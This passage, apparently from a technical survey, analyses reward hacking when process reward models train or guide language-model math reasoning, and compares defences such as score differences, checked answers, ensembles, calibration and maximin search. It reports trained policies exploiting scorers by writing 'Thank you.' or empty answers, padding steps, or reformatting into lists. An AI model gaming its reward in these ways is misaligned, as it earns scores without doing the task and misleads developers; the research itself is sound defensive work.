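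The combined runs used fewer answers, but they relied on PRM800K's human step labels, which the checker-only runs didn't need.

### Whether the minimum invites short or empty solutions

It does, because adding a step can lower a minimum but never raise it. Suppose every honest step gets a random score, spread evenly between 0.6 and 1. The expected minimum of n steps is then

$$0.6+\frac{0.4}{n+1},$$

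which is 0.80 for one step, 0.70 for three and 0.64 for ten. A policy could earn more by merging its steps or leaving some out, even though its reasoning would be no better.

Splitting text into steps gives the policy another way to shorten a solution. Cheng and colleagues' policy, for example, learned to leave out blank lines. They fixed this by subtracting from each token's reward the average reward of the other responses, divided by the maximum response length instead of the actual length. This removed the extra penalty for having many steps, but when the PRM was the only reward, the policy still eventually wrote "Thank you." or nothing at all.

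Rewarding correct answers on a tenth of the problems kept training stable, but a tenth may not always be enough. Suppose an empty response gets a PRM reward of 0.99, while an honest solution gets 0.70 and is right 60% of the time. If a correct answer earns 1 point, as it did in these experiments, the honest solution earns an average of 1.30 on problems with known answers and 0.70 on the rest. Its average over all problems is 0.76, so the policy would still earn more by always writing nothing. With these invented numbers, developers would need answers to about half the problems to reverse the incentive.

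Cheng and colleagues' PRM may have favoured empty responses less strongly than this. The answer rewards may also have kept the policy from sampling empty responses often enough to learn from them. The balance between the two rewards matters, since training collapsed in a run where Cheng and colleagues doubled the PRM's share.

### Score differences and potential-based shaping

Another way to make padding worthless is to reward each step for how much it changes the score. If s_t is the scorer's value for the prefix after step t, and s₀ its value for the problem alone, the rewards add up to

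$$(s_1-s_0)+(s_2-s_1)+\dots+(s_n-s_{n-1})=s_n-s_0.$$

The intermediate scores cancel, leaving the last score minus the first, so a policy can't build up a large total by repeatedly raising and lowering the score.

This resembles potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Their method adds an extra reward to the true one at every step:

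$$F=\gamma\,\Phi(\text{new state})-\Phi(\text{old state}),$$

where Φ, the potential, can be any function of the state, and γ is the discount on later rewards. They proved that the extra reward doesn't change which policies are best. For solutions that end, the argument is short. Set γ to 1 and the potential of every finished solution to 0. The extra rewards then add up to −Φ(start), which is the same for every solution to a given problem, so they can't change how solutions rank.

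The guarantee holds even if the potential is badly wrong, which would make it attractive as a defence against hacking. But score differences lack the guarantee if the total includes the last score. The total then ranks solutions to the same problem by s_n, as an outcome reward model would, and a policy can exploit any errors the scorer makes on finished text. This is why the one-line response in the earlier table gets 0.49 and the full solution only 0.42.

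The guarantee also requires every step to get credit for all later rewards. If the final potential is 0, the extra rewards then contribute −Φ(prefix before step t) to step t's credit. This term depends only on the text generated before step t, so on average it does not push the policy towards any particular next step.

Zhou and colleagues instead credit each segment of text with its own difference:

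$$A_t=U(x,p_t)-U(x,p_{t-1}),$$

where U is PUM's score. This credit depends on the new segment and ignores everything that follows. Suppose one opening raises the score from 0.50 to 0.80 but usually leads to a mistake that lowers it to 0.40. Another raises it to 0.60 and then leads to 0.90. The total change is −0.10 for the first and +0.40 for the second, yet the first opening gets a credit of 0.30 and the second only 0.10. Training would therefore favour the worse opening.

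Own-difference credit is exactly right when the score is the policy's own continuation value. The difference then measures how much the new step changes the policy's chance of success, including the step's usual consequences. An opening that usually led to a mistake would have a low value from the start. PUM's credit is therefore safest where its ranking of prefixes agrees with the policy's actual chances of success, which change as the policy learns.

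### Measuring progress with a different solver

Setlur and colleagues also credit each step with its own change in value, but they deliberately measure the change with a solver other than the policy. They call this solver the prover, and the scorer that predicts its progress a process advantage verifier (PAV). Let q_π and q_μ be the continuation values of the policy and the prover. The credit for step t is

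$$q_\pi(p_t)+\alpha\left[q_\mu(p_t)-q_\mu(p_{t-1})\right].$$

The first term comes from whether the policy's solution is correct. The second is the prover's progress, and α sets how much it counts.

Using the policy as its own prover would add no new information, because training on correct answers already credits steps for changing the policy's chance of success. A different prover can identify useful steps that the policy can't yet turn into correct answers. If the policy almost always fails, a good first step still ends in a wrong answer and gets no reward from a checker, but it can earn a progress reward if it raises the prover's chance of success.

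A very strong prover gives the policy little information about which steps help, because it succeeds after almost any step. Setlur and colleagues found that rewarding a policy with such a prover's continuation value, instead of with progress, produced policies that only rephrased the question, since every restatement received a large reward.

They get a moderately stronger prover by letting the policy make K attempts and counting a success if any of them is right. If the policy's continuation value is q, the prover's is 1 − (1 − q)^K. If a step raises q from 0.10 to 0.20, the prover's value with K = 4 rises from 0.34 to 0.59, a gain of 0.25 instead of 0.10. With K = 32, it rises only from 0.97 to almost 1, so the step seems to matter much less. Four attempts worked best in their search experiments with a 2-billion-parameter policy.

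In their theoretical analysis, the guaranteed improvement from an update grows with how much the prover's progress varies across the steps the policy might take, and shrinks if the prover and the policy value those steps in opposite ways. A prover weaker than the policy can still provide this variation without valuing the steps in opposite ways. The analysis assumes exact continuation values, so it addresses the risk of choosing a bad prover but not the risk that the policy exploits errors in the learned verifier.

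They first tested the idea on a toy task where they could estimate these values almost exactly. The policy had to write a ten-token sequence containing a hidden pattern of five tokens, and earned a reward only for the complete pattern. Adding progress to this reward made training about ten times as sample-efficient, but only with provers of intermediate strength.

On mathematics problems, Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters scored about 7 percentage points higher when trained with PAV rewards than with outcome rewards, and they learned roughly six times as fast. The smaller model was the better prover even for the larger policy. Both provers became weaker than the policies within a few updates, but the fixed verifiers remained useful.

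These gains make severe hacking during the runs unlikely. The setup also limited opportunities for it, because responses could have at most 512 tokens and the policy always received an outcome reward too. But progress had a large weight (α was 5 for the smaller policy and 3 for the larger), so verifier errors could still have influenced what the policies learned.

### Adding checked answers to PUM's rewards

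Zhou and colleagues tested the same kind of combination with PUM, PQM and a PRM. They used GRPO with an answer checker and added half of the learned credit:

$$A=A_{\text{GRPO}}+0.5\,A_{\text{scorer}}.$$

The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved after training, with the average weighted by the size of each set. The last column repeats the averages from training without the checker.

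| Reward | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | Minerva Math | AIME 2024–2026 | Average | Average without checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 76.6 | 52.5 | 29.0 | 16.7 | 55.2 | – |
| GRPO and PRM | 75.4 | 60.0 | 25.4 | 14.4 | 53.6 | 47.9 |
| GRPO and PQM | 71.4 | 60.0 | 19.9 | 10.0 | 49.2 | 48.8 |
| GRPO and PUM | 80.4 | 70.0 | 28.7 | 17.8 | 58.1 | 57.2 |

PUM raised the average by 2.9 points, while the PRM lowered it by 1.7 and PQM lowered it by 6.0. PUM's gain amounts to about 26 of roughly 900 problems, which suggests a real improvement but could be chance. The PRM's loss could also be chance, but PQM's is less likely to be.

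The answer checker only partly made up for a bad learned reward. It raised the PRM from 47.9% to 53.6% but barely helped PQM. PUM gained less than a point from the checker, so most of its performance came from the learned score.

The combination has a weakness when all eight responses that GRPO compares are wrong, because the checker then contributes nothing and the learned score determines the whole reward. This happens in about 66% of groups (0.95⁸) for a problem the policy solves 5% of the time, and hard problems like this are where the policy is most likely to write wrong solutions that look convincing. Zhou and colleagues found that early in training, PUM's credits were on average about ten times as large as GRPO's. They see this as useful guidance when correct answers are rare, and PUM's results support that view, but the same imbalance would make a worse scorer more harmful.

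A checker also can't discourage padding in correct solutions. If four of the eight responses are right, GRPO gives each of them a credit of 1. The PRM then adds half of the difference between its score and 0.5, so a padding line that scores 0.96 gets 1.23 in total, while a useful line that scores 0.80 gets 1.15. In a wrong solution, where the credit is −1, the padding line gets −0.77. Training therefore discourages wrong answers but still favours padding in correct solutions.

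### Tying the scorer itself to outcomes

Developers can also connect the scores to final answers when they train the scorer. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) presents conditional reward modelling, in which the scorer relates each step to the steps before it and to the final outcome. This could help because, with conditional probabilities, harmless padding can't raise the chance that a prefix is sound. If a prefix has a 90% chance of being sound, and the next step keeps a sound prefix sound half the time, the longer prefix has a 45% chance. A padding line that is certainly harmless multiplies the chance by 1, which leaves it unchanged.

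A conditional reward model held up well in Zhou and colleagues' beam searches, where the ordinary PRM collapsed. They left it out of their reinforcement learning comparison because they found no natural way to turn its scores into a separate credit for each segment. Their results therefore don't show whether it would resist exploitation by a policy trained against it.

PRIME, from *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), addresses the mismatch that develops between the scorer and the policy as the policy changes. Its scorer is a language model, and its step rewards depend on how much more likely the text is under this model than under a reference model. PRIME keeps training the scorer on the policy's newest solutions, labelled correct or incorrect by the answer checker. If the policy starts producing a pattern that scores highly but leads to wrong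 answers, those solutions become training examples that should lower the pattern's score.

Retraining the scorer helps only with exploits that change the final answer. A solution that reaches the correct answer of 14 through padding or faulty algebra still passes the checker, so training on the checker's verdicts does not teach the scorer to penalise it. Retraining also has to correct the scorer before the policy comes to rely on an exploit, and Cheng and colleagues saw one run collapse within five updates of the first warning signs.

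In their comparison, a model trained with PRIME averaged 48.9% on the five benchmarks, close to PURE's 49.3% with the PRM alone and below its 53.3% with some checked answers. The models share a starting point but were trained with different procedures, so the comparison can't isolate the benefit of updating the scorer.

### When answers can't be checked

All of these ways of tying the reward to the outcome need checkable answers. PRIME needs them throughout training, and PURE needed them for a tenth of its problems to keep training stable. Even the run in which PUM supplied the only reward depended on them indirectly, because Zhou and colleagues had used checked answers to label PUM's training data.

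The experiments with Clip, Delta, PURE, PAVs and PUM all used mathematics problems with definite answers. Zhou and colleagues note that extending PUM to tasks where the outcome is ambiguous, delayed or a matter of human judgement would require another outcome signal or a learned verifier. A learned verifier would have errors that the policy could exploit.

Clip and the exact minimum don't need known answers, so they stop padding from adding to the total reward in an essay or a research plan as they do in algebra. But both leave the incentive to write almost nothing, and these tasks have no answer checker to counter it. A developer could require a minimum length or certain sections, though a policy could meet those requirements with empty text. People could grade a sample of the finished work, as Cheng and colleagues checked a tenth of their answers, but each grade would take much longer than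 checking a numerical answer.

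## Ensembles and conservative scores

A scorer's mistakes would do less harm if developers knew which scores to distrust. One way to find out is to have several scorers rate the same prefix. If they disagree, at least one must be wrong, and a conservative objective lowers the score accordingly. This helps with mistakes that only one scorer makes, but can't detect a mistake they all make.

### Three rules for combining scores

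Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores R₁ to R_k from an ensemble, which is a group of k scorers that rate the same text:

$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{worst}}=\min_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{penalised}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i\left(R_i-R_{\text{mean}}\right)^2.$$

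Taking the mean of the scores isn't conservative, because one scorer's large overestimate still raises it. The worst-case rule takes the lowest score, which protects against overestimates as long as at least one scorer doesn't make them. A third rule subtracts λ times the variance between scorers from the mean.

Here are invented scores for two branches of the fraction problem. Branch B doesn't double the 7, and branch C uses the sound but unusual 2k/5k approach.

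| Branch | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 | Scorer 3 | Mean | Lowest | Variance | Penalised, λ = 0.5 | Penalised, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (wrong) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.750 | 0.40 | 0.062 | 0.719 | 0.627 |
| C (sound) | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.700 | 0.66 | 0.001 | 0.699 | 0.698 |

B has the highest mean score, but C has the highest worst-case score. B also has the highest penalised score until λ passes about 0.8. The right λ depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. For a PRM that outputs probabilities, the variance can't exceed 0.25, so a small λ changes the penalised score very little.

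### Results with whole responses

Coste and colleagues tested these rules in 2023 on reward models for whole responses, using Gao and colleagues' design. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the gold scores. The proxies had 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion. Each ensemble contained five proxies trained on the same data, with different random seeds for the output layer's starting values and the order of the examples. People often disagree about which of two responses is better, so the researchers also ran a version with 25% of the training labels flipped.

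In best-of-N experiments with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxies reached final gold scores up to about 30% higher than the single-proxy average when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. The worst-case and penalised rules showed no over-optimisation, but the mean over-optimised with noisy labels.

In reinforcement learning, the two conservative rules reduced over-optimisation, but eliminated it only when the researchers added a small penalty on KL divergence, with a coefficient of 0.01. Eliminating it with a single proxy required a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. The ensembles' advantage persisted with larger proxies and more training data.

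### Mistakes that every scorer makes

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using real preference data. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They trained each one as a reward model five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. These had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose a different best response out of 16 more than half the time.

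Ensembles of five scorers improved best-of-N selection on a summarisation task. A larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than the original policy's 85.3% of the time with a single scorer, 87.3% with the mean of five scorers that shared their pretraining, and 90% with the mean of five pretrained separately. The mean usually did as well as the conservative rules or better, and the worst-case rule generally did worse. The benefit therefore came mostly from averaging different scorers, and the conservative rules added little.

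Policies trained with reinforcement learning still hacked the ensembles. One policy learned to format about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the responses in the preference data had that format. Another doubled the length of its summaries. A policy rewarded for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Every scorer in the ensemble gave these changes higher scores, so there was no disagreement to penalise. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the scorers can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction on text far from the training data.

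A short calculation shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose each of M scorers has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two scorers have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is

$$\frac{1}{M^2}\left[M\sigma^2+M(M-1)\rho\sigma^2\right]=\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}\right).$$

With six scorers and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the variance of the mean error is 0.583σ², so the standard deviation falls only from σ to about 0.76σ. Adding more scorers hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would leave 0.71σ. If the errors were independent, six scorers would reduce it to 0.41σ.

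For example, suppose a viable and a non-viable prefix differ in true quality by σ, and the scoring errors are normally distributed and independent between the two prefixes. A single scorer ranks them correctly 76% of the time. Six scorers with a correlation of 0.5 raise this to 82%, and six independent scorers would raise it to 96%.

Shared errors also make an ensemble look more reliable than it is. The variance between scorers measures only the errors they don't share, and averages (1 − ρ)σ². At a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation between scorers is about 0.32σ, but the error in their average has a standard deviation of 0.96σ. A penalty based on disagreement would therefore be small when the average is least reliable.

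Several PRMs with the same design would probably all overrate a response like "Thank you.", which is a serious problem when they are used as rewards. A reward tied to a checked answer would not overrate such a response.

### What makes scorers differ, and what it costs

Changing only the random seed produces some variety. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten reward models disagreed about the same responses even though they had the same training data. Pretraining each model separately produces more variety, but few developers can afford to do that five times. They could instead start from existing models made by different organisations, although those models may have learned from much of the same text.

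Developers can also build an ensemble of PRMs by training each one on different labels. Zhang and colleagues trained three scorers, one on human labels, one on a language model's judgements and one on sampled continuations. The scorers had different strengths, so their errors probably differ too. But disagreement between such scorers doesn't always indicate uncertainty, because they may measure different things. For example, the line "if the numerator is 1, the denominator is −4" should get a high score for correctness and a low score for gain, and both scores would be right.

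Scorers trained on comparisons, such as PUM, have no fixed zero, so one scorer may give every prefix of a problem 3 points more than another does. This offset doesn't affect how the mean ranks those prefixes, but it makes the lowest score and the variance across scorers meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by adding a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

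An ensemble of M separate scorers rates every prefix M times. The largest beam search that Zhou and colleagues ran could score up to 2,400 prefixes per problem, which would require 14,400 ratings with six scorers. An ensemble also needs more memory. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* puts the storage for ten separate reward models at roughly 90 GB.

Developers can avoid most of this extra computation by attaching several small output layers, called heads, to one shared language model. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), a reward model with three heads reached a similar gold score to three separate reward models, and needed one pass through the training data instead of three. However, the heads share all their pretraining, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles with shared pretraining were less robust. The heads are therefore likely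 to have more errors in common than separately pretrained models would.

Disagreement has uses besides lowering scores. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) uses the variance between a PRM's heads, together with each head's uncertainty, to estimate which training steps the PRM scores with low confidence. *VERDICT* (2026) checks reasoning about images and text with several specialised judges. It keeps their pattern of disagreement visible because averaging would hide it, as when scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 have the same mean as three scores of 0.6.

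### Staying close to the original policy

Developers can also be cautious without estimating the scorer's uncertainty, by limiting how far the output moves from what the original policy would write. In reinforcement learning, the usual penalty turns a reward R for answer a to question q into

$$R(q,a)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid q)}{\pi_0(a\mid q)},$$

where π is the policy in training and π₀ is the original. If training has made a response 20 times more likely, the penalty is about 3β. That is 0.03 with the small coefficient that Coste and colleagues combined with ensembles, and 0.60 with the larger one they needed for a single proxy. The deduction is the same whether the response is a new exploit or a better solution. As Eisenstein and colleagues point out, developers want the policy to move away from the original when they can be confident of an improvement.

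Best-of-N has no such penalty, but its divergence depends on n, the number of solutions. Let u be a solution's position in the policy's score ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single sample is equally likely to land anywhere, while the best of n has density nuⁿ⁻¹. The average of ln u under that density is −1/n, which gives the formula for KL divergence that Gao and colleagues used:

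$$\ln n+(n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right)=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Eisenstein and colleagues describe this as an upper bound. The divergence is lower when the policy repeats solutions, and it is zero for any n when the policy always writes the same one.

The formula also shows how quickly a search can move away from the original distribution. A search that keeps one prefix and picks the best of four continuations at each step has a KL divergence of up to 0.64 per step, or 6.4 over ten steps. Best-of-N would need about 1,600 full solutions to reach the same bound, while this search generates about as much text as four full solutions. Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence is a poor guide for comparing different methods, but the calculation suggests that limiting the number of candidates per step is a weak safeguard when there are many steps.

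*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proposes a pessimistic alternative called InferenceTimePessimism. It limits a different measure, the χ² divergence, by accepting or rejecting samples at random. If one maximises the expected score minus β/2 times this divergence, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by

$$\max\left(0,\frac{r-c}{\beta}\right),$$

where r is the response's score and c is whatever constant makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose four equally likely solutions score 0.95, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.40, and β is 0.2. Then c is 0.60, and the solutions get probabilities of 44%, 31%, 25% and 0%. Choosing the top score would always return the first solution. The pessimistic rule still rejects the worst one, but returns the first less than half the time, which limits the damage if its score is a mistake and sacrifices accuracy if it isn't.

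The hedging methods in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) tune how strongly to select for high scores. HedgeTune looks for the setting, such as the number of samples, at which true quality peaks. Best-of-Poisson makes the number of samples random and, for uniformly distributed scores, comes very close to the best trade-off between score and KL divergence. The paper reports that hedging clearly outperformed ordinary best-of-N with little extra computation. However, developers need an independent measure of true quality to find the peak.

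Both papers study finished responses. A step-level search would have to apply such a rule to every partial response, whose true quality is much harder to measure.

### Calibrating process reward models

Researchers began to apply these ideas to PRMs in 2025. A PRM is calibrated if its scores match how often the policy succeeds. For example, the policy should go on to solve the problem from about 70% of the prefixes that the PRM scores at 0.70. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) showed that open PRMs often overestimate the chance of success, especially with weak policies and hard problems.

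They replaced the PRM's output layer with one that predicts several quantiles of the continuation value. If the 10% quantile is 0.30, the true value should be below 0.30 only about one time in ten. They trained this layer on sampled continuations for 500 problems from the MATH training set. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy on MATH-500, the average squared error (the Brier score) fell from 0.241 to 0.069. On AIME problems it fell from 0.194 to 0.003, but the policy solved only 0.4% of them, so a model that always predicted failure would also have had a very low error.

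Calibration doesn't by itself prevent over-optimisation. If it preserves the order of the scores, a search will choose exactly the same prefixes as before. Park and colleagues used it mainly to decide how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for at least one success with probability C is

$$\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For C = 0.99 and p = 0.9, two attempts are enough. If the true probability is 0.3, two attempts include a correct one only 51% of the time.

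In best-of-64 on MATH-500, the uncalibrated PRM overestimated success so much that the sampling budget fell to about one solution per problem. The small Llama policy's accuracy then fell from 47.6% to 22.8%. With the calibrated PRM, the policy reached 46.2% with 64% of the samples. The original PRM ranked the solutions in both cases.

Their beam-search results are more relevant to over-optimisation. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy distilled from DeepSeek-R1, accuracy on MATH-500 was 70.2% with a fixed budget and 85.4% with an adaptive one that generated about 40% as much text. A similar policy based on Qwen improved from 82.8% to 87.4%. For the other four policies, the two budgets gave results within 1.2 points of each other. A smaller search gives the PRM fewer chances to favour a bad prefix, which could explain the improvements, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

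*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) instead uses conditional optimal transport, which guarantees that higher quantiles never fall below lower ones. This substantially improved calibration for PRMs that already ranked prefixes reliably. Reliable ranking matters because changing the scale of the scores isn't enough to correct a scorer that consistently and wrongly ranks branch B above branch C.

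### Lowering uncertain PRM scores

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, trained a single PRM to report its own uncertainty. Their BetaPRM predicts a mean μ and a concentration κ for each prefix, which together describe a distribution over its continuation value. The standard deviation is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}.$$

A prefix with a mean of 0.85 and a concentration of 4 has a standard deviation of 0.16, while one with a mean of 0.80 and a concentration of 50 has a standard deviation of 0.06. Subtracting one standard deviation from each mean gives 0.69 and 0.74, so the second prefix ranks higher. BetaPRM learns from the number of successes among 16 continuations, and its training penalises confident predictions whose mean is far from the observed success rate.

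Li and colleagues tested BetaPRM on problems that include images, choosing among 16 solutions from a policy with 8 billion parameters. Their selection rule took the average step score and subtracted a penalty for each highly uncertain step. Across PRMs built on four base models, BetaPRM's average accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than a standard PRM's. These gains combine the effects of the new training objective and the penalty. In a separate test, they used the uncertainty to decide when to stop sampling and which prefixes to continue. This was more accurate than always writing 16 solutions and used up to 34% fewer tokens.

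*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) brought ensembles to PRMs. It divides a PRM's error into two parts. Suppose a PRM scores a prefix at 0.80, but from that prefix the model that generated its training labels would succeed 75% of the time, and the policy used in the search would succeed 50% of the time. The PRM's own error is then 0.05, and the change of policy adds 0.25.

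BayesianPRM uses several heads on one language model. A small network learns how much weight to give each head for a given prefix. The method then multiplies each weight by e^(−r/β), where r is that head's score, so lower scores count for more. With equal starting weights and β = 0.5, the three scores for branch B in the earlier table combine to 0.62 instead of 0.75, while branch C stays at 0.70.

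The table shows average results on four sets of image-based problems, with an 8-billion-parameter policy and 16 solutions per problem.

| Method | Brier score (lower is better) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | – | 54.3 |
| Standard PRM | 0.209 | 55.0 |
| BetaPRM | 0.225 | 55.7 |
| BayesianPRM | 0.173 | 56.5 |

BetaPRM chose better solutions than the standard PRM even though its calibration was worse, which fits Park and colleagues' point that selection depends only on ranking. BayesianPRM was best at both selection and calibration. Removing its adjustment towards lower scores reduced its accuracy by about 0.8 points on average. This drop is similar to the variation between training runs, though accuracy fell on all four sets.

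The adjustment has the weakness that Eisenstein and colleagues identified. If every head scores a prefix 0.80 because they all learned from the same strong solver, reweighting them still gives 0.80. The method can correct an overestimate caused by the change of policy only when the heads disagree about the prefix's score.

Two other approaches estimate uncertainty from a single scorer. In *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, Song, Ma and colleagues (2026) run a PRM repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off and measure how much its scores change. They found high uncertainty on reasoning unlike the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that this technique may also miss errors far from that data. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) estimates how confident a language model is in its judgement of a step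 after writing out its reasoning. It leaves using that estimate against reward hacking to future work.

The evidence on conservative PRM scores is encouraging but limited. Li's and Qiao's teams tested selection from only 16 solutions, whereas the worst declines in PRM-guided search appeared with 100 candidates at every stage. Neither team used its scores to train a policy, so their results don't show whether a conservative PRM would prevent the collapses seen in reinforcement learning.

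### Disagreement among PUM's students

The spread of the six students' gains measures their disagreement, but Zhou and colleagues average the gains before training, so PUM's score doesn't include it. They acknowledge that the average doesn't fully use the distribution of gains. A developer who sees only the score can't tell whether a prefix helped all six students moderately or helped four a great deal and harmed two.

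One untested possibility is to train PUM on a low quantile of the students' gains, such as the second lowest of the six. These normalised gains are invented:

| Prefix | Gains of the six students | Average | Second lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.8, 1.6, 1.5, 0.9, −0.6, −0.8 | 0.73 | −0.6 |
| Q | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.5 |

P scores higher on the average, but Q, which helps every student, scores higher on the low quantile. The low quantile might suit a developer who doesn't know which policy will finish the solution. With it, the no-prefix solve rate would also affect the comparison. That rate cancels when PUM compares averages, but the second-lowest student may differ between prefixes, and then the two baselines don't cancel.

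Eight continuations per student are probably too few for a low-quantile target. If all six students have a true solve rate of 50%, chance alone puts the second-lowest estimate about 0.11 below the true rate. If their true solve rate is 95%, the gap is about a third as large. The target would therefore penalise prefixes with middling continuation values partly because their estimates are noisier.

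Unlike disagreement between scorers, student disagreement measures how much a prefix's usefulness depends on which student continues it. Several PUMs trained on the same averages could all give an unfamiliar prefix the same wrong score. To cover both kinds of uncertainty, developers would need an ensemble of scorers that each predict the spread of gains as well as the average.

### The cost of caution

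Conservative rules penalise any prefix that scorers disagree about, including good ones. If the two branches in the first table swapped scores, the sound 2k/5k approach would score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40. The mean would keep it, but the worst-case rule would discard it in favour of a faulty line with three mediocre scores. Unusual but correct reasoning is likely to be penalised in this way, because the scorers' training data contains few examples of it. Penalties for leaving the original policy's distribution similarly discourage approaches that the policy rarely produces.

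Conservative scores can also favour trivial steps. Three PRMs that measure correctness would all score "The numerator is a number" near 1, so it would incur no penalty for disagreement. They would probably disagree more about a difficult step that advances the solution. Using such a score as a reward may therefore strengthen the incentive to write trivial lines.

Uncertainty can instead be a reason to keep a prefix. *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) uses a form of Thompson sampling, which randomly draws a plausible value for each prefix and keeps the prefixes with the highest draws. Suppose branch B has a score of 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and branch C has a score of 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.15. Subtracting one standard deviation from each score gives 0.73 for B and 0.55 for C. Thompson sampling with normally distributed draws would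 still rank C above B about 37% of the time.

On GSM8K, with 16 samples, their method found at least one correct solution for 90.5% of problems, compared with 85.8% for a search guided by an ordinary value model. This measure, called coverage, favours methods that produce varied solutions. Joo and Klabjan also try to preserve alternatives, using a maximin search that balances high scores against differences between the prefixes it keeps.

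## Search rules that depend less on the top score

Developers can change how a search uses a flawed scorer's scores without retraining the scorer. Ordinary beam search keeps the highest-scored prefixes, so one kind of overrated mistake can fill the whole beam. A search can instead keep prefixes that differ from each other, return to earlier prefixes, prune less often, or choose the final answer by a vote. But if the scorer scores every bad candidate above every good one, the search can recover only with evidence from outside the scorer.

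### Maximin search

Joo and Klabjan base maximin search on the assumption that a scorer makes similar errors on similar prefixes, such as the faulty branch B and a reworded copy of it. Unlike an ensemble, the method needs only one scorer, along with a measure of how similar the prefixes are.

Suppose the search has to keep m of N candidates. Let sᵢ be the score of prefix i, and let qᵢ be 1 if the search keeps that prefix and 0 if not. Maximin search chooses the set that maximises

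$$s^{\top}q-\lambda\sqrt{q^{\top}Kq}.$$

The first term is the total score of the kept prefixes. K contains the similarity of each pair of prefixes, from 0 to 1. λ (which Joo and Klabjan mostly write as B) sets the strength of the penalty. If the search keeps two prefixes with similarity k, the square root is √(2 + 2k), which is 2 for identical prefixes and 1.41 for unrelated ones.

The penalty comes from a worst-case calculation. λ limits how large the scorer's errors can be and how quickly they can change between similar prefixes. Joo and Klabjan prove that, within these limits, the scorer can overstate the total value of the kept set by at most λ√(qᵀKq). The formula therefore gives the lowest true total consistent with the scores, and the search maximises this minimum.

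The example below has four candidates for two places. Branch B scores 0.85, its reworded copy 0.84, the correct branch A 0.80, and the sound but unusual branch C 0.60. All the numbers are invented, and λ is 0.3.

| Kept pair | Total score | Similarity | Penalty | Total after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and its copy | 1.69 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 1.10 |
| A and B | 1.65 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 1.12 |
| B and C | 1.45 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
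| A and C | 1.40 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.89 |

Ordinary beam search keeps B and its copy, losing both viable prefixes. Maximin search keeps A and B once λ passes about 0.19. If the scorer gave B and its copy 0.95 each, λ would have to pass 0.70. C's score is so low that it would be kept only if λ were above 4. The penalty can therefore keep a good prefix that would otherwise narrowly miss the cut, but not one that scores far below the rest.

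If the search keeps only one prefix, the penalty is λ for every candidate and does not change their ranking. Maximin search therefore does not protect a search of width one, the main case in Joo and Klabjan's failure theorem. The penalty also cannot help any search choose the single solution it returns at the end.

### How the search finds the set and sets the penalty

Keeping 4 of 16 candidates allows 1,820 possible sets, which a computer can easily check. Keeping 16 of 64 allows about 490 trillion. The square root makes the problem harder because the cost of adding one prefix depends on the whole set. Joo and Klabjan get around this by writing the root as a minimum over a new variable, η:

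$$\sqrt{z}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\min_{\eta>0}\left(\eta+\frac{z}{\eta}\right).$$

Once η is fixed, each pair of similar prefixes has a fixed penalty. The algorithm tries values of η between √m and m, each 5% larger than the last, or about 30 values when m is 16. For each value, it builds a set one prefix at a time, choosing at random among the additions that help most. It then swaps kept prefixes for discarded ones as long as a swap improves the result, up to a limit. Finally, it compares all the resulting sets using the original formula and keeps the best.

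The similarities come from the PRM's internal representation of each prefix, so the search needs no extra model. Joo and Klabjan compare the angles between representations and scale the result so that a pair at the median distance has a similarity of 0.61. On 100 problems from MATH-500, accuracy was 79% with the full method, 74% with ordinary distances instead of angles, and 77% without the swaps.

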